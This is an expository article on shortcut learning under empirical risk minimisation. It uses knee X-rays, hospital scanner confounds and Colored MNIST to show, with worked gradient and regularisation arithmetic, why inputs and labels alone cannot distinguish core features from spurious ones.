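# Why models trained by empirical risk minimisation cannot tell concepts from shortcuts

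## Empirical risk minimisation and the kinds of information in an input

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) is the standard way to train a model on labelled examples. It takes a set of inputs, such as X-ray images, with the right answer for each, and searches a family of candidate models for the one with the lowest average error on that set. Least squares regression and most of deep learning work this way. Here, a standard model means a network trained by ERM to predict one label from the raw input, with no other supervision.

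A model can reach a low average error in more than one way. *A Causal Framework to Unify Common Domain Generalization Approaches* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) cites an image classifier trained on photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. The classifier then mistook a husky in snow for a wolf. Snow predicted the label very well in the training photographs but poorly outside them.

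### What ERM guarantees

The theory of when ERM works grew up in the 1970s and 1980s, and Vapnik, in *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory*, gives it in compact form. Inputs x come, independently of one another, from a fixed but unknown probability distribution P(x). A "supervisor" attaches a label y to each input, following a conditional distribution P(y|x) that is also fixed and unknown. The learner has a family of functions f and must choose one. A loss L(y, f(x)) measures how far the prediction falls from the label; the simplest, for classification, is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. The risk of f is its expected loss over the whole distribution:

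R(f) = ∫ L(y, f(x)) dP(x, y)

Nobody can compute this integral, because nobody knows P. What the learner does have is n training examples, and from them the empirical risk:

R_emp(f) = (1/n) · [L(y₁, f(x₁)) + … + L(yₙ, f(xₙ))]

ERM picks the f with the smallest R_emp, with the aim of making R(f) small too. With the 0–1 loss, R_emp is the share of training examples that f gets wrong, and R is the probability that f gets a new example wrong.

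For a single function chosen in advance, the hope is sound: the average over many examples approaches the expectation. But ERM chooses after seeing the data, and in a large enough family some function will fit the examples by luck. Vapnik's condition deals with this. The largest gap between R_emp and R, over every function in the family at once, has to shrink to zero as n grows. How fast it shrinks depends on the family's capacity, which he measures by the VC dimension h, the largest number of points that functions in the family can label in every possible way. For the 0–1 loss, with probability at least 1 − η, every f in the family satisfies

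R(f) < R_emp(f) + √( [h·(ln(2n/h) + 1) − ln η] / n )

For example, a linear rule over ten features has h = 11. With 10,000 examples and η = 0.05, the square root is about 0.098. With a million examples it is about 0.012, so, with 95% confidence, a rule that makes 3% errors in training will make fewer than about 4.2% errors on new cases. A large neural network can have so much capacity for its number of examples that the bound is useless, and Vapnik warns that even zero training error then doesn't guarantee a low error on new cases. Practitioners instead measure the error on a test set, a random part of the data that they keep out of training.

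Both the bound and the test set concern P, the distribution that produced the training data. Suppose a mark in the image agrees with the label in 95% of the training cases, and a classifier uses only that mark. Its risk under P is 5%, and a large enough test set will confirm that figure to any desired precision. In a clinic where the mark agrees with the label half the time, the same classifier has a risk of 50%. If the correlation is reversed, so that the mark agrees in only 5% of cases, the risk is 95%. More data from P improve the estimate of the 5% risk but provide no information about the other two. Such a difference between the training data and the data in use is called a distribution shift, and ERM provides no guarantee under one.

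Even mild shifts in the data reduce accuracy. Zhang and colleagues describe a test in which Taori and colleagues ran 204 models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, on a second collection that other researchers had built by the same recipe a decade later. Every model lost more than 10% in accuracy. That drop alone does not prove that the models rely on accidents like the snow, since the newer photographs may be harder, but it shows how little a good test score guarantees about accuracy on data from elsewhere.

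### Representation and last layer

Zhang and colleagues write a neural network classifier as a feature extractor followed by a linear head. The extractor turns the input X into a vector of internal features, H, called the representation. The head, or last layer, computes a score for each possible label as a weighted sum of these features. In Inception-v3, an image network common in medical work, the extractor turns an X-ray of 299 by 299 pixels into 2,048 numbers. ERM adjusts the extractor and the head together, based only on the final loss. So H can contain information that is easy to read out but that the last layer gives almost no weight.

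### The knee X-ray

*Learning Concept Credible Models for Mitigating Shortcuts* (Wang, Jabbour and colleagues, NeurIPS 2022) uses a medical example to sort the kinds of information in an input. A model has to predict the severity of osteoarthritis, the target Y, from an X-ray of the knee.

Some of the information in the image is a known basis for the diagnosis. As *Cross‐Institutional Five‐Class Kellgren–Lawrence Grading of Knee Osteoarthritis via Multitask Deep Learning* explains, radiologists grade arthritic knees on the five-level Kellgren–Lawrence scale, using features such as narrowing of the joint space, bone spurs and hardening of the bone beneath the cartilage. The known concepts, C, are features like these, which experts can name and which are actually relevant to the label.

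Other features may be just as relevant even though nobody has named them. Wang and colleagues call these unknown concepts, U. In their example, most clinicians asked what a model should look for in chronic obstructive lung disease would mention over-inflated lungs but miss the "saber sheath trachea", a deformed windpipe. An earlier model had picked up this feature, which turned out to be relevant.

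The image also contains traces of the scanner that took it. If people with mobility problems are more likely to be X-rayed on a particular type of mobile scanner, traces of that scanner will be correlated with severe arthritis in the training data. Scanner type is the shortcut, S, which predicts the label through a correlation that may not hold at another hospital.

Telling U from S in real data is hard. Salman, Phadke and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning Analysis of Routine Preoperative Knee Radiographs for Five-Year Prediction*, studied patients about to have one knee replaced and predicted from an X-ray of the other knee whether it too would need replacing within five years. They scored models by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect). A model using a single frontal X-ray had an AUC 0.114 higher than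 one using clinical records plus an automated Kellgren–Lawrence grade. Among knees with grade 3 or 4, surgeons replaced 11.3% in the third with the lowest predicted risk and 52.7% in the third with the highest.

So the film holds information that the grade leaves out. This could be U, or finer detail of C, since the grade reduces a whole image to five levels. Some of it could also be S, because the data came from a single institution and blacking out the knee joint itself only lowered the AUC from 0.837 to 0.800, a drop within the margin of error. Salman and colleagues checked for text burned into the films and found that it contributed almost nothing, which removes one candidate shortcut but not the others.

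### The causal graph

Wang and colleagues arrange these letters in a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects. The image X has a relevant part, where a change would change the label, and an irrelevant part, where it would not. The relevant part consists of C and U, and solid arrows connect it to Y. Solid arrows represent relations that hold everywhere. The shortcut S has a solid arrow only to the irrelevant part, because changing the scanner alters the image's grain or contrast but does not add or remove a bone spur. A dashed line connects S to the relevant concepts, representing a correlation that exists in training but may break afterwards. A model can therefore predict the label from the scanner's traces in the image, and its predictions will be good as long as that correlation holds.

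C and U together make up the core features, those whose relation to the label stays the same when conditions change. Papers also call them stable, invariant, causal or content features, with non-core, style or spurious features on the other side. Zhang and colleagues put the same idea into a formula. For data from source d, such as one hospital,

P_d(core, non-core, X, Y) = P_d(core, non-core) · P(X | core, non-core) · P(Y | core)

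Only the first factor, which describes how often each core feature occurs with each non-core feature, depends on d. By assumption, features produce an image and core features determine the label in the same way for every d.

### Correlated, yet without effect

The dashed line tends to confuse people because it lets a feature predict the label very well even though changing the feature would not change the label. Suppose 500 patients have severe arthritis and 500 have mild arthritis, and 400 of the severe cases and 100 of the mild ones went through the mobile scanner. A patient from the mobile scanner then has an 80% chance of being severe, against 20% for a patient from the fixed one, so a model that predicts severity from the scanner alone is right 80% of the time. If we scan all 1,000 patients again on the fixed scanner, there are still 500 severe cases, since no knee has changed. But the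 model now predicts mild arthritis for everyone and is right half the time.

The property that this model lacks has a definition, due to Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*. Write X(s) for the image that a patient would have had if the scanner had been s, with all else the same. A predictor f is counterfactually invariant to S if

f(X(s)) = f(X(s′)) for all s and s′

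Strictly, the definition requires this only "almost everywhere", which allows exceptions of probability zero. Wang and colleagues adopt it and stress that invariance differs from independence. Among the 1,000 patients, a model that judges severity flawlessly from bone spurs is invariant to the scanner, yet it will call 80% of the mobile-scanner patients severe, because 80% of them are. Requiring predictions to be uncorrelated with the scanner would rule out this model, even though its judgements are correct.

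The definition cannot be checked directly in ordinary data, because each patient has only one image from one scanner. Veitch and colleagues derive a condition that an invariant predictor must meet in data that record S, and it depends on whether the label causes the features or the features cause the label. If the label causes the features, predictions must be independent of S among cases with the same label. If the features cause the label, and S and Y are linked through a common cause, predictions must be independent of S across all cases together. The two conditions are generally incompatible, and meeting the right one is necessary but not sufficient for invariance. Knee X-rays can fit either case, depending on the label. Arthritis as a disease causes bone spurs, whereas a severity grade that a radiologist read off the film is an effect of what the film shows.

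Veitch and colleagues name two mechanisms besides real causal influence that can produce such correlations. One is confounding, where something else affects both S and Y. For example, people who review books may be more cheerful than people who review clothes, and also more willing to mark a review as helpful. The other is selection, where the way a dataset was collected creates a correlation between S and Y. If a film dataset includes only films with at least 100 reviews, and only excellent horror films get that many, then genre will predict the score within the dataset even if it doesn't outside it.

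Whether S is a shortcut depends on the intended use, not on S alone. Veitch and colleagues leave it to the analyst to judge which dependencies are spurious for a given use. Steinmann, Divo and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, make the same point with photographs of waterbirds and landbirds, in which waterbirds mostly appear against water. The background is spurious if the goal is to classify the bird, but if the goal is to classify by habitat, the background is the relevant feature and the bird's own characteristics are spurious. The pictures and labels could be identical in both cases.

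(Usage differs a little. Steinmann and colleagues speak of a shortcut only once a model relies on the spurious feature, while Wang and colleagues give the name to the feature. The latter habit makes it easier to ask separately whether a shortcut is present and whether a model uses it.)

### Scanners and hospitals in real data

The mobile knee scanner is a made-up case, but similar real cases are well documented. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) pooled chest X-rays from two hospital systems, one with pneumonia in 34.2% of its images and the other in 1.2%. Predicting pneumonia from the hospital system alone gave an AUC of 0.861. A network trained on the pooled images reached an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the same two systems and 0.815 on images from a third.

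Many differences between hospitals could explain that drop, so Zech and colleagues also built training sets that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each site. When the rates were equal, the network did about as well at the third hospital as on new images from the first two. When the rates differed tenfold, its score on the pooled hospitals rose, but the gain did not carry over to the third. This is good evidence that the correlation between hospital and disease caused the drop.

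Networks differ in how much they rely on shortcuts. In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) could identify the scanner model from a hip X-ray with an AUC of 1.00. Their fracture detector had an AUC of 0.78, but this fell to 0.52, close to guessing, on test patients chosen so that age, scanner, department and similar variables no longer predicted fracture. Another team's fracture detector kept its AUC of 0.99 when they ran a similar test that matched patients on fewer variables.

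A test set drawn from the same pool as the training data can fail to reveal even a gross error. Pritha, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Auditing Liver Fibrosis Staging under Scanner Shift*, examined liver scans from three machines, on which cirrhosis made up 38%, 61% and 52% of cases. On one machine, their model detected cirrhosis with an AUC of 0.726 when the training data included scans from that machine, and 0.171 when it did not. The cause was a processing error that had left the liver region empty in 115 of 460 examinations, and evaluation on the pooled data did not reveal it. Because of this error, the gap does not measure how much an ordinary change of scanner would reduce performance.

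### One claim, three questions

Wang and colleagues state that a standard model trained by ERM "cannot distinguish among C, U, and S". They use this claim to motivate their own methods, which add concept labels, and do not argue for it at length. Steinmann and colleagues similarly observe that a model learning to tell waterbirds from landbirds receives only images and labels, with no information about what makes a waterbird. Zhang and colleagues attribute the problem to gradient descent, the step-by-step procedure that does the minimising, because it picks up strong and simple correlations whether or not they involve core features.

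These claims are about different things, and the source of the strongest one qualifies it. Wang and colleagues note that, for linear models, when S is not a linear combination of C and U, only one solution has the lowest loss, and a standard model given enough data will find the right weights. The model would then give S no weight, even if nobody had pointed S out. So "cannot distinguish" is too coarse, because it covers three separate questions.

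The empirical risk is a formula, so we can check whether anything in it treats a core feature and an equally predictive shortcut differently.

An objective that does not distinguish core features from shortcuts could still lead to the right model if the core features predicted the label better than the shortcut did. But two worlds with the roles of core feature and shortcut exchanged could produce exactly the same inputs and labels, in which case no amount of data would help tell them apart.

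Whether a trained network keeps the kinds of information apart is a question about its representation and its last layer, and the evidence is easy to misread. Pritha and colleagues could recover the scanner from every representation they tested, with AUCs from 0.857 to 0.998, but how well they could recover it did not predict how well the model performed on a new scanner. The review *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) cautions that being able to recover the scanner or hospital from a representation does not show that the model relies on it. To show reliance, an experimenter has to alter the cue, break its link with the label, or compare images of the same tissue taken under different conditions.

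## What the training signal says about each feature

At each step, gradient descent computes the gradient, the slope of the average loss with respect to each weight, and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the loss. The labels affect the network only through this gradient. If ERM treated a bone spur differently from an equally predictive trace of the scanner, the difference would have to appear in the gradient.

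### The gradient for one weight

Take a last layer with a single output. Its score for example i is

f_i = w₁·h_i1 + … + w_m·h_im + b

where h_ij is the value of feature j in the representation and w_j is the weight on that feature. The squared loss, ½(f_i − y_i)², has slope f_i − y_i with respect to the score, and the score has slope h_ij with respect to w_j. By the chain rule, the slope of the loss with respect to w_j is the product of the two, (f_i − y_i)·h_ij.

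Classifiers more often use the logistic loss. The label y is 0 or 1, the model turns its score into a probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−f)), and the loss is −[y·ln p + (1 − y)·ln(1 − p)]. Since p changes with f at the rate p(1 − p), the slope of the loss with respect to the score is −y(1 − p) + (1 − y)p = p − y. Multiplying by h_ij, as before, gives (p_i − y_i)·h_ij. The lecture notes for Stanford's machine learning course CS229 point out that this looks identical to the rule for squared loss, even though p is a nonlinear function of the score.

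So both losses lead to one formula. If e_i is the prediction error on example i, either f_i − y_i or p_i − y_i, then

slope for w_j = (1/n) · [e₁·h_1j + … + eₙ·h_nj]

The training signal for a feature is the average, over the training examples, of error times feature value. For a feature with mean zero, this equals the correlation between the feature and the error, times the standard deviations of both. The error's standard deviation is the same for every feature, so two features can get different updates only if they differ in standard deviation or in correlation with the remaining error. The formula does not depend on whether the feature is a real ground for the label.

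The textbook chapter *Logistic Regression* works through a training step for a model that judges whether a review is positive from its counts of positive and negative words. The first training review is positive and contains three positive words and two negative ones. With all weights at zero, the predicted probability of a positive review is 0.5 and the error is −0.5, so with a learning rate of 0.1 the weights move to 0.15 and 0.10. The count of negative words gets a *positive* weight because it was above zero in a review with a positive label. According to the chapter, later reviews should correct this, and they will if negative words mostly appear in negative reviews. Training does not correct the weight on a shortcut in this way as long as the shortcut's correlation with the label holds throughout the training data.

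The earlier example of 1,000 knee patients shows how a feature's scale affects its weight update. Severe arthritis is coded as +1 and mild as −1, and the mobile scanner as +1 and the fixed one as −1. Scanner and label agree for 800 patients and disagree for 200, so their average product is 0.6. If a bone-spur feature, also coded ±1, agrees with the label for 950 patients, its average product with the label is 0.9. Under squared loss with all weights at zero, the error is −y, so the first step raises the bone-spur and scanner weights in the ratio 0.9 to 0.6. But if the network represents the scanner as ±2, the scanner's average product becomes 1.2, and its weight gets the larger update even though the scanner predicts the label less well.

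### The signal passed back to the extractor

The extractor learns from the same errors. The slope of the loss with respect to a feature's value is

slope for h_ij = e_i · w_j

and the slope for a parameter inside the extractor is the sum of these terms, each multiplied by how much that parameter changes the feature. The new ingredient is w_j, the weight that the last layer currently gives the feature.

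In the simplest case a feature is h = a·s, where s is a trace in the image and a is the gain the extractor applies to it. The slope for a is w times the average of e·s, and the slope for w is a times the same average. Because a and w each multiply the other's growth, a feature that already has a large gain and a large weight grows more from the same correlation than one that has neither. This advantage goes to whichever feature gets ahead, whether it is a bone spur or a scanner trace. The two slope formulas are the exact form of what Zhang and colleagues say about gradient descent.

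### A shortcut that copies the concept

Wang and colleagues use a linear regression to work through the extreme case, where the concept and the shortcut are equally predictive. The input is X = [C, S, U], where C is the known concept, S is the shortcut and U is the unknown concept, each a single number. The label is Y = C + U. In the training data, S equals C in every example, while C and U are not perfectly correlated.

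Give the three features the weights a, s and u. Because S = C, the prediction on any training example is (a + s)·C + u·U. This matches C + U everywhere only if a + s = 1 and u = 1. The first condition leaves one number free. Calling it t, the predictors with zero loss are exactly

Ŷ = (1 − t)·C + U + t·S

for every real t. At t = 0 the model ignores the shortcut. At t = 1 it ignores the known concept, and the training loss is zero in both cases. The unknown concept keeps its full weight throughout, since nothing else in the input can replace it.

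These solutions all have the same empirical risk, so choosing one requires another criterion. A common one is the smallest L2 norm, meaning the smallest sum of squared weights. That sum is (1 − t)² + t² + 1, and its slope, 4t − 2, is zero at t = 0.5, so half of the weight that should go to the concept goes to the shortcut.

Gradient descent from zero ends at the same place, by symmetry. The slope for a is the average of e·C and the slope for s is the average of e·S, and these are equal because C and S are equal in every example. The two weights start equal and always receive equal updates, so they stay equal whatever the learning rate and the order of the examples. Since they must add up to 1, each ends at 0.5.

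If the weights start elsewhere, their difference stays fixed instead. Starting from a = 0 and s = 0.4, gradient descent ends at a = 0.3 and s = 0.7. This is a case of a general result for linear regression, which *Overparameterized Nonlinear Learning* (2018) states as convergence to the global optimum closest to the starting point. *Neural Network Approximation* (2020) puts it in terms of the component of the weights that the data do not "see": the starting point sets it, and training leaves it unchanged. Here that component is the difference between a and s. According to *Theory of Deep Learning III* (2018), the argument holds for a broad range of losses, because every update is a combination of the training inputs. (With logistic loss and perfectly separable classes the weights never settle, which raises problems of its own.)

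### The effect of size

Wang and colleagues' example covers only two features of the same size. The arithmetic below extends that example and is not in their paper.

Let the input hold B·S instead of S, so that the shortcut is B times as large as the concept. With a weight v on it, zero loss requires a + B·v = 1. The smallest a² + v² under this condition is at a = 1/(1 + B²) and v = B/(1 + B²). The shortcut's share of the prediction is the weight times the size:

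t = B·v = B²/(1 + B²)

At B = 3 the share is 0.9. The square arises because a feature's size affects both its weight and how much that weight changes the prediction. A feature three times as large gets updates three times as large, so its weight ends up three times as large. Each unit of that weight also moves the prediction three times as far.

*Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (Khani and Liang, 2020) derives a more general formula for the weight on a spurious feature. The spurious feature s = β·z is a linear function of the core features z, so it adds no information. If θ holds the true weights of the core features and Π is the projection onto the directions that the training data cover, the minimum-norm solution gives s the weight θᵀΠβ/(1 + βᵀΠβ). Setting θ = (1, 1) for C and U and β = (B, 0), with training data that cover both directions,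 gives B/(1 + B²), as above.

If the correlation breaks, the model's error is t·(S − C), whatever U is. If C and S both have mean zero and variance 1, and their correlation in the new data is ρ, the mean squared error is 2t²(1 − ρ). That is 2t² when S is independent of C, and 4t² when S equals −C.

| Size B of the shortcut | Its share t | Error in training | Error, S independent of C | Error, S = −C |
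|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0 | 1.28 | 2.56 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0 | 1.62 | 3.24 |

A model that used only U and left out C would have an error of 1. The standard solution has the same error at B = 1 once the sign flips, and a larger error at B = 3 even when S is merely independent. If U also has variance 1 and is independent of C, the label's variance is 2, so under a flipped sign the B = 3 model is worse than one that predicts the average label for everyone.

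However, weight on a redundant feature is not always harmful. In a small example from Khani and Liang, the true label is 2z₁ + 2z₂, the spurious feature is s = z₁ + αz₂, and the only training example has z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0. Without s, the minimum-norm solution puts weight 2 on z₁ and none on z₂, because the data contain no information about z₂. With s, it puts weight 1 on z₁ and 1 on s, which amounts to a weight of α on z₂. The true weight on z₂ is 2, so for any α between 0 and 4 the model with the spurious feature is closer to the truth, provided that s keeps its relation to z. The training example is the same for every α, so whether the spurious feature helps is a matter of luck.

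### Penalties on the weights

Practitioners often add a penalty on large weights to the empirical risk, but the two usual penalties are limited as ways to remove redundant features. The L2 (ridge) penalty is a multiple of the sum of squared weights, and the L1 (LASSO) penalty is a multiple of the sum of their absolute values. *Learning Credible Models* (Wang, Oh and colleagues, 2017), an earlier paper from the same group, explains the limitation. When two features are perfectly correlated, the loss depends only on the sum of their weights. It is therefore the same however that sum is divided between them, and the shape of the penalty alone determines the division.

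Under the L2 penalty, the concept C and the shortcut S contribute equally to the prediction when they have the same size. If the shortcut is B times as large, its share of the prediction is again B²/(1 + B²). A stronger penalty shrinks both contributions but does not change their ratio.

The L1 penalty behaves differently but is no better at separating the concept from the shortcut. For two features of equal size, |1 − t| + |t| equals 1 for every t from 0 to 1, so which of these solutions the model learns depends on the details of the solver. If the sizes differ, the sum is (1 − t) + t/B. This is smallest at t = 1 when B is above 1, so the model drops the concept, and at t = 0 when B is below 1, so it drops the shortcut. L1 produces the short list of features that people want from an interpretable model, but it selects them by size. *Learning Credible Models* warns that LASSO can select features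 merely associated with the outcome over those known to affect it.

Rescaling every input to the same variance sets B to 1, which restores the even split under L2 and the tie under L1. It also requires a separate column for each feature, which an X-ray does not have. A penalty can break the tie in favour of C only if its designer specifies which feature is C, and the concept-based remedy that Wang and colleagues propose is based on this idea.

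### When the copy is inexact

The example depends on S being an exact copy. To see why the solution is unique once S is no longer a linear combination of C and U, leave U aside, so that Y = C, and let C and S have variance 1 and correlation ρ. With weights a and s, the expected squared error is

(s − ρ(1 − a))² + (1 − ρ²)(1 − a)²

Unless ρ is ±1, this is zero only at a = 1 and s = 0. So even at a correlation of 0.99, the model that ignores the shortcut has the lowest error, and gradient descent will converge to it from any starting point, given enough data and steps.

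"Enough steps" can be a great many, though. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, use a standard result for squared loss, which holds for linear models and for extremely wide networks. The error splits into independent directions, and along each one it shrinks as e^(−ηλt), where η is the learning rate, t is time and λ, the direction's eigenvalue, measures how much the data vary along it. In the two-feature case the directions are the sum of C and S, with λ = 1 + ρ, and their difference, with λ = 1 − ρ. Starting from zero, with time measured in units of 1/η, the weight on the shortcut is

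s(t) = ½·[e^(−(1−ρ)t) − e^(−(1+ρ)t)]

At ρ = 0.6, the shortcut's weight rises to 0.24 and then decays toward zero. At ρ = 0.99, the sum of the two weights is learned 199 times as fast as their difference. By t = 5, the shortcut's weight is 0.48 and the training error is 0.0045, less than half a percent of the label's variance. Most people would stop training at that point, but if S then flipped sign, the error would be 0.90. With continued training, the shortcut's weight doesn't fall below 0.05 until about t = 230.

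A ridge penalty has a similar effect to stopping early. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, studied linear regression with many features, where the label depends only on a core part x of the input and a spurious part y is correlated with x. They measured reliance on y by replacing x with an unrelated core part and checking whether the model's output still varied with the original label. Least squares without a penalty has no such reliance on average, because its solution equals the true weights plus a term that comes only from label noise. Adding a ridge penalty introduces reliance on y, which is stronger when x comes closer to determining y, and when y varies mostly along a few dominant directions, as a uniformly blue background does. A very heavy penalty removes this reliance, but only by shrinking the whole prediction towards zero.

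In the two-feature case with a ridge penalty of 0.1, the shortcut's weight is 0.07 at ρ = 0.6 and 0.43 at ρ = 0.99. Practitioners choose the penalty by its error on held-out data from the same source, which tends to increase reliance on the shortcut. Bombari and Mondelli prove that, with enough examples per feature and uncorrelated core features of equal variance, the penalty with the lowest such error lies in a range where reliance on the spurious part is positive and still rising with the penalty. The shortcut can help on held-out data because it is present there too, as when boats in both the training and test sets have blue backgrounds.

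The second condition is that the shortcut S must add nothing to what the model already has. In practice a network detects the core feature C imperfectly. Suppose it has only C plus random noise of variance 0.25, and the shortcut's correlation with C is 0.9. The unique least-squares solution then gives a weight of 0.43 to the noisy reading of C and 0.51 to the shortcut. More data will not change these weights, because the shortcut helps predict the label in the training distribution.

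Lim and colleagues find a related effect in clustered data, where the examples that follow the shortcut form large clusters and the exceptions form small ones. When the cluster centres lie at right angles, the direction of a cluster containing a proportion π of the data gets a weight of size πm/(v + πm²), where m is the distance of its centre from the origin and v is the variance within clusters. With m = 1 and v = 0.1, a cluster holding 45% of the data gets 0.82 and one holding 5% gets 0.33. With v = 0.001, the two are nearly equal, at 1.00 and 0.98. In this formula, the variance plays the same role as a ridge penalty. They also trained a small nonlinear network on four clusters. Its decision boundary similarly tilted towards the larger clusters when the variance was large, and depended only on the clusters' positions when it was very small.

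It is doubtful how far the reassuring result for unpenalised regression carries over to real networks. Bombari and Mondelli trained a two-layer network on coloured digits and on photographs of boats and trucks. The network had far more parameters than training examples, and it still relied substantially on colour and background with almost no penalty. Their proposed explanation uses a simpler model, in which a wide first layer has random, fixed weights and only the last layer learns. In the limit of large width, this model makes the same predictions as linear regression with a ridge penalty, and that penalty is above zero even if nobody has added one. Its strength depends on how nonlinear the units are. In their experiment, it was about 0.05 with the common tanh unit, and the model relied on the spurious part. With a nearly linear unit it was about 0.005, and the reliance almost disappeared.

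## Why inputs and labels alone do not reveal which feature is the shortcut

A shortcut can improve a model's predictions even when the network reads every feature perfectly, provided the shortcut helps predict the part of the label that the core features leave unexplained. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) introduced the standard test case, Colored MNIST, which is based on the MNIST collection of handwritten digits.

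### A shortcut that improves the best prediction

Arjovsky and colleagues first give each image a provisional label, 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9. They then flip this label with a probability of 25% to get the final label, so the shape of the digit agrees with the final label 75% of the time. Next, they colour the digit red or green to match the final label, but use the other colour for 20% of the images in one training environment and 10% in the other. Colour therefore agrees with the label 85% of the time in the pooled training data, but only 10% of the time in the test set.

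Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, write the pooled training data as a joint distribution over two binary features:

| | Colour agrees with label | Colour disagrees with label |
|---|---|---|
| Shape agrees with label | 0.6375 | 0.1125 |
| Shape disagrees with label | 0.2125 | 0.0375 |

Every entry is a product, such as 0.75 × 0.85 = 0.6375, because the colour depends on the label and not directly on the shape.

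Shape and colour indicate different labels in 0.1125 + 0.2125 = 32.5% of cases. By Bayes' rule, the label indicated by colour is then correct with probability 0.2125/0.325, or 65.4%. When shape and colour indicate the same label, that label is correct with probability 0.6375/0.675, or 94.4%. The most accurate classifier therefore always predicts the label that colour indicates, and it is right in 85% of cases, against 75% for a classifier that uses only shape. More data, a larger network or a better optimiser would only bring ERM closer to the colour rule.

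Under the logistic loss, shape still affects the model's confidence. The log-odds are ln(0.75/0.25) = 1.10 for shape and ln(0.85/0.15) = 1.73 for colour. The model adds them when the features agree and subtracts shape's from colour's when they disagree, which gives the 94.4% and 65.4% above.

When colour's agreement with the label falls to 10%, the colour rule's accuracy also falls to 10%, while the shape rule's stays at 75%. The model's confidence becomes misleading too. Its average logistic loss rises from 0.35 to 1.38, whereas predicting 50% for every image would give a loss of 0.69. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) gives the same 90% error rate for a version of the problem with two bits of input.

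Real networks come close to this. Arjovsky and colleagues trained a network by ERM that scored 87.4% on the training environments and 17.1% on the test set. No rule based on shape and colour can beat 85% on the training environments, so the extra 2.4 points there must come from memorising individual images.

Label noise is essential to this problem. Arjovsky and colleagues show this in a small regression where the core feature X₁ has variance σ², the label is Y = X₁ + noise of variance σ², and the shortcut is X₂ = Y + noise of variance 1. Least squares gives X₁ the weight 1/(σ² + 1) and X₂ the weight σ²/(σ² + 1). The shortcut's weight rises from 0.09 at σ² = 0.1 to 0.91 at σ² = 10, where using the shortcut alongside X₁ reduces the mean squared error from 10 to 0.91.

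Whether a shortcut improves the best prediction also depends on what the shortcut follows. Suppose the painter had matched 85% of the colours to the provisional label, before the random flips. Colour would still agree with the final label 67.5% of the time, but it would add no information once the shape was known, so the best predictor would ignore it. In the knee example, the scanner's traces improve the best prediction if the choice of scanner also reflects pain and stiffness that track severity but hardly show in the image, but not if it reflects only damage visible on the film.

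### One distribution, two worlds

So far, we have stipulated that shape is the core feature. Lin and colleagues describe two ways of generating the data that differ in which feature is core.

The shape world is Colored MNIST. A fair coin determines the shape, and the label copies the shape with probability 0.75. The colour then copies the label, with probability 0.8 in one environment and 0.9 in the other.

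In the colour world, a fair coin flip determines the colour. The label copies the colour with probability 0.85. The shape then copies the label with probability 0.8 in one environment and 0.7 in the other.

Pooling the two environments in equal parts gives the same table of four probabilities in both worlds, so a learning algorithm that receives only images and labels has no basis for returning a different model in each. But the right model differs between the worlds. If the shortcut's agreement with the label drops to 10% in each world's test set, the shape rule scores 75% in the shape world and 10% in the colour world, while the colour rule scores 10% and 85%. A classifier that chooses between the two rules at random, with any fixed probability, whenever shape and colour disagree cannot score above 45% in both worlds.

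Lin and colleagues built the colour world as a real dataset, MCOLOR, and trained several methods on both. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), proposed by Arjovsky and colleagues, is given the environment of each example and looks for features whose relation to the label is the same in every environment. EIIL needs no environment labels. It trains an ERM model, uses it to split the data into artificial environments, and looks for features that are stable across them. LfF ("learning from failure") gives more weight to examples that a deliberately biased first network gets wrong. The figures are accuracies in percent.

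| Method | Given environments? | Colored MNIST, training | Colored MNIST, test | MCOLOR, training | MCOLOR, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 86.4 | 14.5 | 86.3 | 80.1 |
| IRM | Yes | 71.4 | 66.4 | 84.9 | 84.7 |
| EIIL | No | 72.5 | 67.2 | 74.0 | 17.8 |
| LfF | No | 76.7 | 21.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 |
| ERM on the core feature alone | No | 75.2 | 72.1 | 85.0 | 85.0 |

EIIL assumes that whatever the initial ERM model relied on is the shortcut, so it relies on shape in both Colored MNIST and MCOLOR. Shape happens to be the core feature in Colored MNIST, so on that dataset alone EIIL looks as good as IRM while needing less information. ERM does well on MCOLOR for an equally accidental reason, since it relies mainly on colour in both datasets and colour is the core feature in MCOLOR.

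The training accuracies also support the argument. They differ between the two datasets by at most 1.5 points for ERM, EIIL and LfF, as expected if these methods learn much the same model on both, but by 13.5 points for IRM.

### The general theorem

Lin and colleagues prove that this ambiguity extends beyond two binary features. They define the core features as the direct causes of the label. Their Theorem 1 states that any joint distribution of inputs and labels that arises from core features and shortcuts can also arise from a different assignment of roles, in which at least one former shortcut is a cause of the label.

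The proof rests on the fact that a joint distribution can be factored in any order. Writing V for the core feature and S for the shortcut,

P(V) · P(Y | V) · P(S | Y, V) = P(S) · P(Y | S) · P(V | Y, S)

The left side describes a process in which V produces the label, while the right side describes one that starts from S. To turn the right side into a mechanism, Lin and colleagues draw a random number η uniformly between 0 and 1 and feed it through the inverse of the label's cumulative distribution given S. In Colored MNIST, if the colour stands for 1, the label is 0 when η is at most 0.15 and 1 otherwise; if the colour stands for 0, the threshold is 0.85. A second random number then produces the shape from the label in the same way. The resulting data have the original distribution, but now the colour generates the label. With several core features, the construction can replace just one of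 them with the shortcut.

The theorem guarantees that an alternative world exists, but not that it is plausible. For the knee X-rays, the scanner's grain would determine the severity grade in that world, and the grade would then produce bone spurs. Any radiologist would reject this using knowledge of knees and scanners that the images and labels do not contain.

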